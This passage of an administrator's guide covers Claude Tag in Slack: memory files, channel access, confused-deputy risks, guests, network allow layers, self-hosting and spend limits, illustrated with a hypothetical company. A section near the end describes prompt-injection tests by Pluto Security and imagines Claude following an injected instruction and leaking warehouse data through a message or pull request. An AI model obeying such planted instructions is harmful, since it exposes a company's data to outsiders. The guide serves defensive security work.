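As an Owner, Ines can see the notes without asking Claude. According to Anthropic, the Activity page in the admin settings has a Memory tab, and she can also open the memory files from the workspace's settings page, or from a channel's if it has one. Anthropic states in its settings guide that only an Owner can edit or delete entries there. In July, an Admin could still view the files but not change them. Pluto wrote at the time that Admins could edit them too, which contradicts Anthropic's description.

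Owners of the company's Claude organization can also read the notes Claude saves for private channels, though colleagues in other channels cannot. If Claude has saved the contract's end date in the notes for #legal, Ines can read it in the admin settings, even if the lawyers have never invited her to the channel.

The memory files are the best place to look for planted facts, because a false workspace note could have come from any public channel. Pluto recommends reviewing the files periodically. Ines would have to know enough about each team's work to recognize a wrong entry, so it may be better for Tomas and Ruth to check their own channels' notes while she concentrates on the workspace notes.

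### When a channel changes between public and private

Suppose Ines makes #data-eng private, perhaps because of the warehouse credential attached to it. The channel keeps its notes, and Claude can still read and add to them there. But Claude can no longer add to the workspace notes from #data-eng, and the channel's messages should stop appearing in workspace search.

Making #data-eng private doesn't delete the workspace notes that Claude saved while the channel was public, so Claude can still use them in #analytics. If one of them includes the date of the contract, the date stays there until an Owner deletes it from the workspace's memory files. Anthropic says Owners can do this one file at a time from the workspace's settings page.

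Making a private channel public is riskier. If Pellworth opened #legal to the whole company, the channel's notes would also stay with it, and Claude would keep reading them. Anyone who joined could then ask what Claude remembers and get the end date that the lawyers saved while the channel was private.

Under the July rule, Claude stopped reading a private channel's notes once the channel became public, and new sessions used the workspace's memory instead. Even then, Pluto's guide warned against making a channel public to "reset" it. An administrator who remembers the July rule would now expect the old notes to drop out of use, but they will become available to every colleague who joins.

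Before opening #legal, Ines should therefore read its memory files and delete whatever the rest of the company shouldn't see. The lawyers can do part of this by asking Claude in the channel to list its notes and forget the sensitive ones. Creating a new public channel would be safer, because it would start with no channel notes and #legal could stay private.

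## A member asks for data she cannot open herself

Ruth's sales figures for November look too low, and she suspects the program that loads orders into the warehouse. Its code is in one of the two repositories that Ines granted to #data-eng, and Ruth can't open that repository on GitHub. She writes in the channel, "@Claude which orders does the loader leave out?" Claude copies the repository into its sandbox, reads the code and replies that the loader skips every order without a delivery date.

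Claude used the access that Ines had given the channel, and nothing checked the request against Ruth's own GitHub permissions. By contrast, Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack and how to configure it* (2026) explains that Slack's own GitHub integration uses the GitHub login of whoever types the command and can access only what that person can see.

### The confused deputy

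Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program with more rights than the person directing it. If it uses those rights for anyone who asks, people can do things through it that they couldn't do themselves. The usual remedy is to make the program check what the requester is allowed to do.

Claude behaves the same way whatever Ines meant by the grant, but her intent determines whether anyone at Pellworth is confused. If she wanted everyone who can join #data-eng to be able to learn from the code, Claude did what she intended. If she was thinking only of Tomas's team, she accidentally opened two repositories to the whole company.

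A company could solve the confused deputy problem and still show people data they aren't entitled to see, because everyone in a channel can read the answers Claude posts there. If Tomas had asked the question in #data-eng instead, he would have passed a check on his permissions, since he can open the code himself, but Ruth would still have read the answer. To prevent that, Claude would have to check who is in the channel before posting, or reply to Tomas privately.

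### Why Anthropic accepts it

Anthropic chose this design knowingly. One reason is that no single person is always the right one for Claude to act for. Another is predictability. Anthropic writes, "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked." Ines can test a request once in #data-eng and expect the same access for everyone there, and Tomas can hand a half-finished thread to a colleague without Claude losing access partway through.

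Anthropic also argues against giving Claude a member's personal credentials. If Claude worked in #data-eng with Tomas's Google login, a colleague could try to get it to open his private files. Anthropic said in June that with service accounts, a shared channel "can never become a side door" into anyone's documents. Tenable adds that the arrangement limits people with broad access. Ines may be able to change the warehouse under her own login, but she can't do so through Claude in #data-eng, where its account is read-only.

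For cases like Ruth's, Anthropic suggests limiting each channel's access to what its least-privileged member should have. This works well in a small private channel where everyone has similar rights. In #data-eng, the least-privileged member is Ruth, or whichever employee joins tomorrow, so Ines would have to remove the channel's access to both repositories. She granted that access so that Claude could trace failed data loads to code changes, which it could no longer do. Following the advice limits Claude most in mixed teams, such as the engineers debugging alongside a product manager in Anthropic's own example.

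### The case against

In *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, Borah (2026) calls the confused deputy problem in Claude Tag "authorization laundering". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published the article in August. Borah works on product strategy at Akto, which sells security for AI agents, and recommends the kind of control such companies sell.

In Borah's hypothetical example, a product manager gets Claude to roll back a software deployment that the manager could not have rolled back alone. The article reports no real incident of this kind. The same request would fail at Pellworth, where Claude can only read the warehouse and usually submits code changes as draft pull requests for engineers to review. The danger is greater in a channel where Claude's account can change a live system.

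Borah wants a check each time Claude calls a tool or reads data. The check would take into account the requester's permissions, Claude's access, the sensitivity of the data and the company's policy. This would stop Ruth's request. But Borah doesn't explain whose permissions would count once Tomas and Ruth have both given instructions in a thread, or what to check when a routine runs without a request. Anthropic designed agent identity for these cases.

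The objection about channel membership is harder to answer. People join Slack channels to follow a project or because a colleague added them, and Borah points out that joining also lets them use whatever Claude can access there. Dern (2026), in *Claude Tag: Agent Identity and the NHI Governance Gap*, makes the same point for Oasis Security, another vendor. In Dern's example, a company adds a marketer to a private channel for a product launch. She can then ask Claude for figures from a data warehouse she can't access herself, and for any keys that engineers left in the code. After the launch, the channel goes quiet, but its members remain and Claude keeps its access.

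The channel's access is predictable, but that doesn't prevent this, because whoever added the marketer was probably thinking about the launch and not about the warehouse. Anthropic warns administrators that when they attach a bundle to a public channel, "the channel's join policy becomes the effective access control". Like Pluto, it advises keeping powerful credentials in private channels. Pellworth would have to either make #data-eng private or accept that any full member of the workspace can join and question Claude about the two repositories.

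A private channel protects data only if someone controls the invitations. Tenable recommends letting only named administrators add people to channels with sensitive access, and reviewing the membership list together with the bundles. Otherwise, a colleague who invites Ruth to a meeting channel may also give her access to a database.

### What Tenable reported and what came of it

Tenable, a security company that says it has an ongoing partnership with Anthropic, submitted a report about the access model on June 30, 2026, a week after the launch. It used HackerOne, a service for reporting security problems. Anthropic replied a little over two hours later, explaining in detail how the access model works. On July 1, Tenable sent further comments about what administrators see when they configure access. On July 2, Anthropic confirmed that it had passed these comments to the product team to consider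 for the setup steps and the documentation.

Tenable doesn't report a fix, and its July 15 article presents the behavior as a design that administrators need to understand, not as a vulnerability. Anthropic has since changed the setup steps and the documentation, though not necessarily because of Tenable's comments.

According to Tenable, connectors that use OAuth, a way of giving a program access to an account by signing in, also reused the credential of the administrator who had connected them. This weakens Anthropic's promise about personal credentials. Tenable gave Google Drive as an example. GitHub was an exception because Claude has its own app there. If Ines had connected Drive by signing in as herself, everyone in the channel could have asked Claude about files that only she could open.

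Anthropic now explicitly tells administrators to connect an account made for Claude instead of their personal login, because anyone in the channel can use the connected account. For Google services, it recommends either a service-account key or signing in with an account created for Claude. For some other services, administrators can choose an option such as "Sign in to Amplitude as Claude". However, Anthropic doesn't say that the form rejects a personal login. Ines followed Anthropic's instructions when she made Claude's two Google accounts. A company that connected Drive in the first weeks after launch should check whose account it used.

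### Who may ask

By default, anyone in the Slack workspace can use Claude in a channel it has joined, with or without a Claude account. An Owner can narrow this with one switch, which differs by plan:

- **Team:** "Restrict to your organization" requires each person to have a connected account in the company's Claude organization. It doesn't always apply in channels shared with other companies.
- **Enterprise:** "Restrict to roles with Claude Tag access" requires a connected account and also a role that includes permission to use Claude Tag.

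Suppose Ines wants to stop Ruth from using Claude. She first turns on the Enterprise switch, because role settings don't affect who can use Claude while it is off. She then creates a custom role without the Claude Tag permission and assigns it to a group that includes Ruth. Ines must also change Ruth's role type to Custom, because every built-in role includes the permission. Even then, Ruth keeps access if she belongs to another group whose role includes it.

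If Ines gets all this right, Ruth sees a private notice when she tags Claude, and her messages no longer prompt it to join a conversation. If she replies in a thread that Tomas started, Claude can read her reply as background but doesn't act on it. According to Anthropic, the July version of the rule was stricter, and Claude could see only that she had posted, not what she wrote.

The switch isn't much use in Ruth's case, though. It would stop her from using Claude in #analytics and direct messages as well as in #data-eng, because Anthropic offers no way to list who may ask in a single channel. It would also block every colleague without a connected Claude account. Ruth could still read the answers in #data-eng or ask Tomas to put her question to Claude.

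The switch also covers only messages sent by people. Claude can still reply when an app, a bot or an automated Slack workflow posts a message that includes @Claude. If Pellworth had a workflow that posted the contents of a form in #data-eng, Ruth might be able to reach Claude by putting her request in the form. Anthropic doesn't discuss that possibility, but Ines should look for such workflows before she relies on the switch.

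Controls based on a person's network or country don't stop a member from getting data through Claude that she can't open herself. Messages to Claude reach Anthropic from Slack's servers, so a company's list of approved network addresses doesn't apply to them, and Claude doesn't check where a sender is. Anthropic blocks sign-in from countries it doesn't support, so it advises companies with staff there to require sign-in. However, someone who has already connected an account can still send messages from anywhere.

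### Guests, group DMs and other companies

The rules for people who aren't full members of the workspace have changed the most since July. The table shows where Claude answers and what access it has.

| Where | July 2026 | Default now | The most an administrator can allow now |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A channel with a guest | Off unless an administrator allowed it | Off | Full access, except for workspace search and reading other channels |
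| A Slack Connect channel, shared with another company | Off, with no way to turn it on | Off | Only what applies to that channel itself |
| A group DM among colleagues | Not available | On, with the access set for the workspace and all of Slack | No access specific to one group DM |

Suppose Pellworth hires a consultant and adds her to #data-eng as a guest. Under the default setting, "Restrict", Claude posts a notice and stops answering. Ines or a Claude Tag admin can choose "Channel only" instead, and an Owner can also choose "Full access".

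"Channel only" would still let the consultant ask Claude to query the warehouse or read the code, because Ines attached the warehouse and the two repositories directly to the channel. The setting removes only the access a channel inherits, regardless of how sensitive it is. Claude would therefore lose the harmless company handbook, which comes from a bundle on all of Slack. A separate channel for the consultant, with its own narrow bundle, would be a better choice.

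Unlike members, guests can't stop or restart Claude's work, and if a guest clicks "approve" on a tool or permission request, nothing happens. Claude also doesn't publish web pages while a guest is present. If a thread was already running when the consultant joined, the next message from a Pellworth employee restarts it with the reduced access, according to Anthropic.

The same setting now governs Slack Connect channels, so an administrator can easily open Claude to more channels than intended. If Ines chose "Channel only" for the whole workspace because of one consultant, Claude would also start answering in the channels Pellworth shares with suppliers. She can avoid this by changing the setting only on the page for the consultant's channel.

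Once Claude answers in a Slack Connect channel, the other company's staff can also ask it questions, and it uses the channel's own connectors and repositories for them. If Ines attached a bundle directly to the channel before Pellworth shared it, that bundle still applies afterwards. Inherited bundles don't apply, except any that she attached specifically for Slack Connect. On Enterprise, the role switch prevents the other company's staff from using Claude. On Team, the corresponding switch may not prevent this, so Anthropic tells Team customers to set the guest setting to "Restrict" if they want to keep Claude off.

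Whatever Ines chooses, Claude can't search Pellworth's workspace, read its other channels or run routines when it's in a Slack Connect channel. It won't continue a thread that began before the companies shared the channel. It also doesn't reply to the other company's Claude, so the two agents can't instruct each other there.

Group DMs have no settings page of their own. If Ruth and Tomas add Claude to one, Claude can read the handbook there but not the warehouse or the code, because Ines attached those only to channels. Any restriction on who can use Claude also applies. If the group includes a guest, Claude follows the workspace's guest setting, and if it includes someone from another company, Claude never answers. Ines can't turn Claude off in group DMs alone. She would have to turn off all direct messages to Claude or turn Claude off for the whole workspace.

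In July, Claude refused to answer in a channel shared by two of a company's own workspaces. It can now answer there if both workspaces belong to the same Claude organization, but it uses only the access and settings that apply to all of Slack.

### Ruth's own connectors in the channel

The June argument for agent identity depended on keeping personal credentials out of shared channels, and in July members' personal connectors worked only in DMs, according to Anthropic. In early September, Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* described channel support for a limited number of organizations. Sébastien's notes page *Claude Tag* dates the public announcement to September 24. The feature is now on for every Team customer. Enterprise was to follow, according to the same notes, so Ines can check her settings page to see whether Pellworth has it.

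If it does, suppose Ruth asks Claude in #data-eng to compare the loader's rules with her forecasting plan, which is in her own Google Drive. Claude reads the code through the channel's access. For the plan, it first shows her a prompt that nobody else can see, with three choices:

- **Allow:** Claude uses her connectors and posts the result, unless a check flags it as sensitive. She then sees it first.
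- **Allow with review:** Claude shows her every result before posting it.
- **Don't allow:** Claude leaves her connectors alone for this request.

Ruth can save either of the first two choices for future tasks in all channels, and Claude then starts those tasks without showing the prompt. Claude reads the plan with her permissions, and the work is recorded under her name. The confused deputy problem does not arise in this part of the task, because Claude can reach only what Ruth can.

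Tomas can't use Ruth's connectors. If he asks for something in the same thread, Claude uses the channel's access for his request or offers to use his own connectors. While Claude works on Ruth's task, it takes direction only from her and treats Tomas's messages as information. If he writes, "Post the rest of her plan too", Claude shouldn't do it. Claude also shouldn't follow instructions hidden in a document or web page it reads during the task.

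The first of these protections is firmer than the second. Anthropic says outright that other people can't use Ruth's connectors, but it says only that it designed Claude not to let them redirect her task. The second protection depends on Claude recognizing an instruction it should ignore, which it can fail to do. Pluto Security and Tenable published their findings in July, before this feature existed.

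The controls on what other people see are weaker. The detailed work stays in a session that only Ruth can open, but everyone in #data-eng can read the result once Claude posts it. The sensitive-content check looks for things like passwords, salaries, medical details, customer deals and unannounced plans. Anthropic calls it "a screen, not a guarantee", and it doesn't test whether the others in the channel could open the same document. Personal connectors therefore solve the first of the two problems but make the second more likely, because they bring private material into a shared conversation. Ruth would be wise to choose "Allow with review" for anything she wouldn't post herself.

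On Enterprise, an administrator can make that review compulsory for everyone, and an Owner can add topics for the check to look for, such as board meetings. In September, an Owner could also impose the opposite rule, "Share without review", but that option is no longer in the settings. No setting turns the feature off for a whole organization. To keep a service out of channels, Ines would have to restrict its connector in the organization's settings. She could also stop these tasks by disabling the Claude Opus 5 model, a side effect of how Claude runs its checks, but that would affect everyone who uses the model elsewhere.

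### The two additions Anthropic announced

In June, Anthropic announced two future additions relevant to Ruth's original request. With "just-in-time credential grants", a person could approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening Claude's access. An "identity-aware overlay" would let Claude act only when both the channel's access and the requester's own permissions allowed it. In July, Tenable described both as optional additions to the channel model. In August, Borah advised companies to set up access as if the overlay didn't exist.

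The overlay had not shipped by early December 2026. Anthropic says that under its current rules, Claude can read and summarize a document for someone whose own account can't open it, if the channel's connector can. The overlay would refuse that request.

The one-time approvals probably haven't shipped either, though the evidence is less direct. Anthropic has a rule that guests can't give approvals in threads, so Claude does ask for some there, but Anthropic doesn't describe these as giving Claude access that the channel lacks. Its release notes through November 12 don't mention either addition, but they also leave out personal connectors in channels, so the omission is weak evidence. The prompt for personal connectors resembles a one-time approval, but it lets Claude use access Ruth already has, without giving the channel's Claude any new access.

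Ines can get some of the overlay's effect by giving a channel no shared connector for a sensitive service and having members use their own. If she did this with the contracts in #legal, Claude could open a contract there only for someone who could already open it. But the lawyers would lose any routine that watches for contracts about to expire, because routines never use a member's own connectors.

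## A request from the sandbox to a company system

Ruth now knows that the loader skips orders without a delivery date, but not how much this has distorted her November figures. In the same #data-eng thread, she asks Claude how many November orders are in the warehouse, so she can compare the number with the sales team's count. The warehouse is a company system outside Claude's sandbox.

### One query to the warehouse

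Suppose Pellworth's warehouse runs on BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analyzing large amounts of data. The request then goes through these steps:

1. Claude writes a database query in the thread's sandbox, a Linux virtual machine with about 16 GB of memory, and sends it to BigQuery's web address. The request contains no key.
2. Agent Proxy receives the request and looks for a rule that allows it. It finds the connector in "warehouse-read", which lists BigQuery's address.
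3. Agent Proxy takes the key from the credential store, a separate system that holds the keys administrators have entered. It exchanges the key with Google for an access token and attaches the token to the request.
4. BigQuery recognizes Claude's service account, checks what that account may read, runs the query and returns the count.
5. Claude reads the count and posts it in the thread.

If Claude also makes a spreadsheet, Ruth should ask Claude to post it in the thread, because files that exist only in the sandbox disappear when Anthropic's system releases the sandbox.

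The token's scope and the service account's roles both limit what Claude can do in BigQuery. The scope is read-only, so Google refuses calls that create tables, delete them or load data into them. But according to Anthropic, queries still run with whatever permissions the account's roles grant, so Ines should let the account view only the datasets Claude needs. If she gave it the same role on the whole Google Cloud project, Claude could read every dataset there.

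Requests to Snowflake, another warehouse service, take the same route, but its access tokens expire after 15 days by default, so someone has to keep replacing them. Ines would also have to enter the exact address of Pellworth's Snowflake account. Anthropic doesn't let administrators save a wildcard for all of snowflakecomputing.com, which would also cover other customers' accounts.

Some warehouses can't be connected this way. Agent Proxy carries only HTTP and HTTPS, so a database that accepts only its own protocol needs a web interface in front of it. The warehouse must also accept connections from the internet. Pellworth can limit those connections to Anthropic's published addresses, but Anthropic also uses these addresses for its other services and doesn't offer customers their own. The warehouse still needs the credential to distinguish Pellworth's Claude from other traffic.

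### What keeping the key out of the sandbox protects

In the sandbox, Claude runs code it may have just written and reads material from other people. If the warehouse key were there, a mistake or a malicious instruction could lead Claude to print the key in a reply or save it in a repository. Anyone who found it could then query the warehouse from their own computer until Ines revoked it.

Anthropic's general advice on running agents securely is to keep credentials outside the agent's environment, so that they stay protected if something goes wrong inside it. Agent Proxy does this even for services that require more than an attached key. Amazon's cloud, for example, requires a signature calculated from the secret key. Pluto Security reports that the sandbox signs the request with placeholder values, and Agent Proxy signs it again with the real ones. Pluto criticized several of Claude Tag's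 defaults but called this part of the design "genuinely strong".

The design protects the key much better than it protects the data. The rows that BigQuery returns go into the sandbox, and Claude may quote them in the thread. Anyone who wants to misuse the access has to go through Claude, within the limits Ines has set, but those limits may be broad.

Agent Proxy also can't protect other copies of the key. When Ines creates a BigQuery key, Google downloads a file containing it to her computer, and she should delete that file once the connection works. An Owner can undo the protection by putting a key in an environment variable. An environment is the configuration that a channel's sandboxes start from, and every session that uses the environment can read its variables. Anthropic warns Owners not to put secrets in these variables.

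Pellworth could use a newer kind of connection to Google Cloud that needs no stored key. Claude presents a short-lived token that identifies Pellworth's organization and the agent making the request. Google exchanges the token for a temporary credential, which only Agent Proxy holds. Anthropic describes this agent as Claude's identity in one Slack channel, so Pellworth can grant a Google Cloud role to a single channel's agent.

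This option removes the risk of a leaked key but makes a different setup mistake possible. The tokens for all Claude Tag customers come from the same issuer, so other companies' agents can authenticate on Google's side unless Pellworth adds a condition there that accepts only its own agents. Those other agents would still need a role to read anything. Google doesn't require the condition. Anthropic's form requires the administrator to tick a box confirming that the condition has been added, but nothing checks that it has.

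### Which hosts the sandbox can reach

Before a request leaves the sandbox, Agent Proxy compares its destination with three sets of rules, which Anthropic calls allow layers. The request goes through if any of them allows it.

| Layer | Hosts it allows | Does a credential go with the request? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A connector's allowed websites | The hosts an administrator listed for that credential | Yes |
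| A domain entry | A host an administrator added for a bundle, a workspace or a channel | No |
| The environment's network access | By default, a list of package registries and developer sites | No |

Suppose Tomas asks Claude to check the status page of a software vendor. No layer covers the page, so Agent Proxy blocks the request, and Claude names the blocked host in the thread. Ines adds a domain entry for it, and about a minute later Tomas can try again in the same thread. By default, a new domain entry allows only the request types meant for reading, though Ines can change this. Data can still leave through these requests, because a web address can contain data.

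Because permission from one layer is enough, narrowing another may have no effect. If Ines deletes a domain entry for a host that the environment also allows, Claude can still reach that host. Pluto Security therefore advises reviewing all three layers together. According to Anthropic, the one exception is that when a domain entry names a host and permits only reading, the environment's setting can't add permission to send data there.

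Ines could also allow every host by entering "*" as a domain. Requests would still carry no credentials unless a connector covered the host, and private network addresses would stay blocked. Pluto advises against allowing every host, and nothing at Pellworth requires it.

### The default list of developer hosts

Anthropic describes the sandbox's outgoing traffic as "default-deny", but a new environment can reach more than 100 listed hosts and groups of hosts before Ines configures anything. Most are sources of software for programmers, such as the Python and JavaScript package registries, which Claude often needs to run or test code.

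Some entries are much broader. The list in Anthropic's guide to cloud environments includes every address under amazonaws.com, googleapis.com and r2.cloudflarestorage.com. Amazon, Google and Cloudflare rent out storage at these addresses to anyone, and Anthropic notes that Google's hosts serve every Google Cloud project. A request to a listed host could therefore reach a stranger's storage. It might carry Pellworth's data, though not its credentials, which leaves a gap in a rule meant to keep data from going to unapproved places.

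As an Owner, Ines can close most of it by creating a shared environment with "Allow package managers" unchecked, which removes the default list, and assigning that environment to particular channels. Ruth's query would still work, because the connector separately allows BigQuery's address. Tomas would lose more, since Claude could no longer install packages from the usual registries unless Ines allowed them one by one. #legal is the obvious place to start, because the lawyers don't need software packages.

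The June 2026 documentation described a stricter default. In its setup instructions, Anthropic gave a public package registry as an example of a host that an administrator had to add, and said that everything else stayed blocked. By July, Pluto was describing the environment's setting as a third layer. It isn't clear whether the product changed or the June instructions left that layer out. An administrator who relied on those instructions should check which environment each channel uses now.

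### GitHub and web search

GitHub requests and Git operations, the commands that copy code and upload changes, go through a separate GitHub proxy instead of the three layers. This proxy also keeps the real credential outside the sandbox. It limits private code to the repositories an administrator has granted to the channel and rejects attempts to delete a branch, a separate line of work on the code.

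However, the GitHub proxy doesn't limit which existing branches Claude can update. If Tomas wants a person to approve every change to the main branch, he has to require that on GitHub itself. According to Pluto, Claude can't change GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated builds and tests, and no setting lifts that block.

Some connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to other software. Pluto found that requests to make changes through these connectors also leave by a separate route. The sandbox's network rules therefore can't stop Claude from sending data through a tool it has permission to use.

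Web search is also outside the rules, because it runs on Anthropic's servers and not in the sandbox. Claude can therefore search even from a channel where Ines has allowed no outside hosts. A search returns content from matching pages, which Claude can read and cite. Opening one of those pages requires a separate request from the sandbox, which one of the layers must allow, so Claude may quote a page and then report that it can't open the link.

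The web search setting for Claude's ordinary chat service has no effect on Claude Tag, so Ines can't use it to turn search off here. Pluto doesn't consider search a way to get data out, because it only returns results to Claude. The search terms do leave the sandbox, but they go to Anthropic by the same route as the rest of the session. The larger concern is that search lets Claude read text written by strangers, regardless of which hosts Ines has blocked.

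### Pluto's checks of the network block

On July 8, 2026, Pluto asked Claude to contact a website that the testers controlled and that no layer allowed. Agent Proxy refused the connection. The testers looked in Anthropic's record of network requests for that hour and found one matching entry. It listed the host, the denial, the reason for it, and the Slack user, channel and thread.

Pluto also tried Claude's tool for reading web pages, in case it used a less restricted route. The testers asked for a summary of an ordinary page on another unlisted host. Agent Proxy blocked that request too, before Claude received any of the page or any credential was involved. Unique text that the testers had put on the page did not appear in Claude's reply.

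Slack visits posted links to build previews, so a tester could mistake its visits for Claude's. Pluto checked the network address and the software identified in each request, and found that none of the visits came from Claude.

The checks are good evidence that the block worked in Pluto's workspace. The results match Anthropic's documentation, and the record supports what the testers saw. It also shows Agent Proxy denying a different user's request to an unrelated host. But the checks covered only hosts that no layer allowed, and Pluto doesn't report testing whether data could reach an outsider's storage through the default list. The record also omits some kinds of traffic, including GitHub traffic.

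### When Claude reads a malicious instruction

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content that a model reads during a task, such as a support ticket or a web page. Its author may have no access to Pellworth's Slack. The instruction can work because the model receives both the user's request and the outside content as text, and has to judge which instructions to follow.

Besides the instruction file it planted in a repository, Pluto tried prompt injections through Slack messages and other GitHub content. Claude refused the harmful instructions in every case and usually pointed them out. The tool that fetches Slack history helps by labeling the messages as untrusted and including an instruction to treat them as data.

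Even so, these refusals give Pellworth less assurance than the network block does. The model judges each request afresh, which is why Pluto expects an attack to succeed eventually. Pellworth's channels may also use newer models, which may be better or worse at resisting the same attempts.

Agent Proxy compares the destination with a list, without assessing the intent behind the request. An unlisted host therefore stays blocked even if an instruction has convinced Claude to contact it. Ines can test this herself and find the result in the record. However, the check doesn't detect a harmful request to a listed host.

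If Claude fails to refuse a malicious instruction, the damage depends on what it can reach from the channel. Suppose it follows one in an error report that Tomas has pasted into #data-eng. Claude could query the warehouse and read the two data repositories, then put what it found in a Slack message or a pull request, because it has permission to create both. It couldn't open the lawyers' contracts, change the warehouse or use the private code in other repositories.

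The same failure in #legal could expose the contracts in the session. Claude hasn't been granted any repositories there and can't post outside the channel, but it could still reach the default list of developer hosts. This is another reason for Ines to give #legal the stricter environment.

Pluto recommends separate channels for reading and for making changes, so that Claude doesn't have write access in a busy channel where many people can post. Pellworth doesn't do this in #data-eng, a public channel where Claude can also propose code changes.

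### Running the work on company machines

By default, every sandbox runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. Team and Enterprise customers can instead use self-hosted environments, which run Claude's sessions on computers inside the company's own network. The feature is in public beta, and an Owner has to turn it on. *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, Anthropic's announcement, recommends the hosted version for most companies because self-hosting requires engineers to set up and maintain the machines.

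Self-hosting keeps only some of the company's data on its own machines. Copies of repositories, software that Claude builds and other session files stay there, and the company is responsible for removing them. The conversation still goes to Anthropic, including the results of Claude's tools and any code Claude reads. Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments* explains that this is true even if the company runs the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic also stores the transcript.

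Claude Tag sessions can run in a self-hosted environment, but Claude can't currently use access bundles or administrator-added connectors there. If Ines moved #data-eng to a self-hosted environment, Claude would lose the access in "warehouse-read" that Ruth's query depends on.

Pellworth could let the sessions reach the warehouse from inside its network, which would help if the warehouse didn't accept connections from the internet. But Pellworth would have to supply the credentials itself, and Claude can use any credential that its session can read. Anthropic advises creating a short-lived credential for each session and giving it only the access that session needs.

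The company also has to enforce its own limits on outgoing traffic. In its deployment guide, Anthropic tells companies to block everything except the hosts a session needs, and says its product "can't verify or enforce this". If Pellworth skipped that step, Claude's code could try to contact any host the company's network allowed, including internal systems that Anthropic's sandbox could never reach.

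Ines would also need to consider who could get code to run on those machines. Any member of Pellworth's Claude organization can start a session in any of its self-hosted environments. If she assigned one to #data-eng, anyone allowed to use Claude in that channel could also start sessions there, including, by default, people without a Claude account. Anthropic therefore recommends that the machines hold only data and credentials that all of these people may read. It also recommends a separate container, or isolated workspace, for each session, because sessions that share one can read and change each other's local copies of transcripts and memory.

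## A month of spending under organization and channel limits

Pellworth's usage balance covered Ruth's query about the November orders, as it does all of Claude's billable work in channels and group DMs. If she had asked in a one-to-one DM from her connected Claude account, the query would have counted toward her own seat's usage limits. Pellworth pays no extra per-seat charge for having Claude in Slack.

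### What draws on the balance

According to Anthropic's *Set a spend limit*, there is no charge when Claude reads a channel, decides whether to reply, or gives a short reply from what it already knows. Since August, Claude has used context from across the channel to decide when to join a conversation. Before that, a simple classifier judged each message alone. The extra reading increases usage, but Anthropic promised in *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) that it would not count toward any limit and that the update came "at no additional cost today". The word "today" leaves room for a later charge, but the reading is still free.

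Charges begin when Claude starts a working session, which it can do without being tagged. If Tomas posts a theory about a bug and a colleague posts supporting evidence, Claude may open a thread and investigate at Pellworth's expense. Members can prevent this by turning off "Respond automatically" for the channel, unless Ines has blocked them from changing its settings.

Pellworth may also have to pay for trials of one-to-one DMs by employees who haven't connected a Claude account. Each employee's trial lasts at most seven days and ends sooner if their usage reaches $50, or the default channel limit if Ines has set that lower. Twenty such employees could use $1,000 between them, and the usage page wouldn't show where the money went because its breakdown lists only channels. Ines can prevent these charges by setting the default limit to zero, turning off DMs, or requiring everyone to have a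 connected account, but each of these also affects other uses of Claude.

### Funding the balance and limiting it

A spend limit caps how much of the balance Claude Tag can use in a month, but doesn't add money to the balance. On the Team plan, Claude won't respond in channels until an Owner buys usage credits. Anthropic charges for usage credits at its standard API rates, the prices software developers pay to use its models.

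Pellworth is an Enterprise customer that pays by invoice, so Claude can start work without any prepayment, and the bill has no upper bound until Ines sets a limit. Companies that buy through a reseller don't have the page for setting one.

Ines can set three kinds of limit:

- The **organization limit** covers all of Claude Tag's billable work in every paired workspace. It resets at the start of each month.
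- A **channel limit** covers one channel. In July, Ines could set one only for a channel with its own scope, but now she can set one for any channel.
- The **default limit** applies separately to each channel without its own limit, and to each group DM.

She sets the organization limit at $1,000 and gives #data-eng a limit of $300. She sets no default, so only the organization limit applies to the other channels.

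The $1,000 is partly a guess, because Anthropic publishes no guidance on what a typical task costs. It suggests choosing an affordable limit for the first month and adjusting it after looking at what each channel spent.

Companies that started in the summer had a cheaper way to find out what they would spend. Anthropic's *Claude Tag launch promo for Claude Team and Enterprise* offered $25,000 in credit to each eligible Enterprise organization and $2,500 to each Team organization with at least 10 paid seats. The credit covered work in channels but not DMs, and any unused part expired on September 1, 2026. An Enterprise organization that used $1,000 a month in channels in July and August would have paid nothing for that work and forfeited about $23,000. If it checked only the usage page, it might have learned little about its costs, because that page shows work covered by a credit as $0.00.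 The separate analytics page shows what the work would have cost.

### The month in numbers

Suppose #data-eng has a busy start to the month. The amounts below are running totals at list price, meaning before Pellworth's 15% discount.

| Day | #data-eng | All other usage | Total | What happens |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | :--- |
| 10 | $225 | $190 | $415 | First warning for #data-eng |
| 13 | $270 | $240 | $510 | Second warning for #data-eng |
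| 15 | $300 | $280 | $580 | Claude stops work in #data-eng |
| 21 | $300 | $450 | $750 | First warning for the organization |
| 26 | $300 | $600 | $900 | Second warning for the organization |
| 29 | $300 | $700 | $1,000 | Claude stops work in every channel |

The current Claude Tag documentation puts the warnings at 75% and 90% of each limit, so those are the figures to plan around. Some administrators may expect the second warning at 95%, because Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?*, a support page from around the launch, gave 75% and 95%. The second warnings would then have come at $285 and $950. Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend* mentions both pairs, but it describes alerts for Claude Enterprise in general, with 75% and 90% for administrators and 75% and 95% for users.

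Claude posts each warning at the top level of the channel where it was working when usage crossed the threshold. The organization's first warning could therefore appear in #legal, where Ines isn't a member. She may also get a general Enterprise alert, but Anthropic doesn't say whether those cover a Claude Tag limit. She would be safer checking the usage page around mid-month or asking people in each channel to pass warnings on.

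On day 15, Claude stops work in #data-eng but continues in #analytics and #legal. On day 29, it stops in those channels too, and in group DMs. Employees with connected accounts and suitable seats can still use one-to-one DMs, because the organization's Claude Tag limit doesn't apply to those DMs. The free short replies don't count toward any limit, so Claude may still be able to give them in channels, although Anthropic doesn't say so.

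The invoice for this usage is $850, because the limit counts list prices and the 15% discount comes off afterwards. The share for #data-eng is $255. If Ines has $1,000 to spend, she can set the limit at about $1,176 ($1,000 divided by 0.85). Otherwise, Claude will stop each month with $150 of her budget unspent.

Because of the same difference, two of Anthropic's pages can show different totals for the same spending. The usage page shows spending at list price, while the billed figures on the analytics page include the discount. At the end of this month, the usage page would show $1,000 and the analytics page would show $850 billed.

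### When the limit interrupts a task

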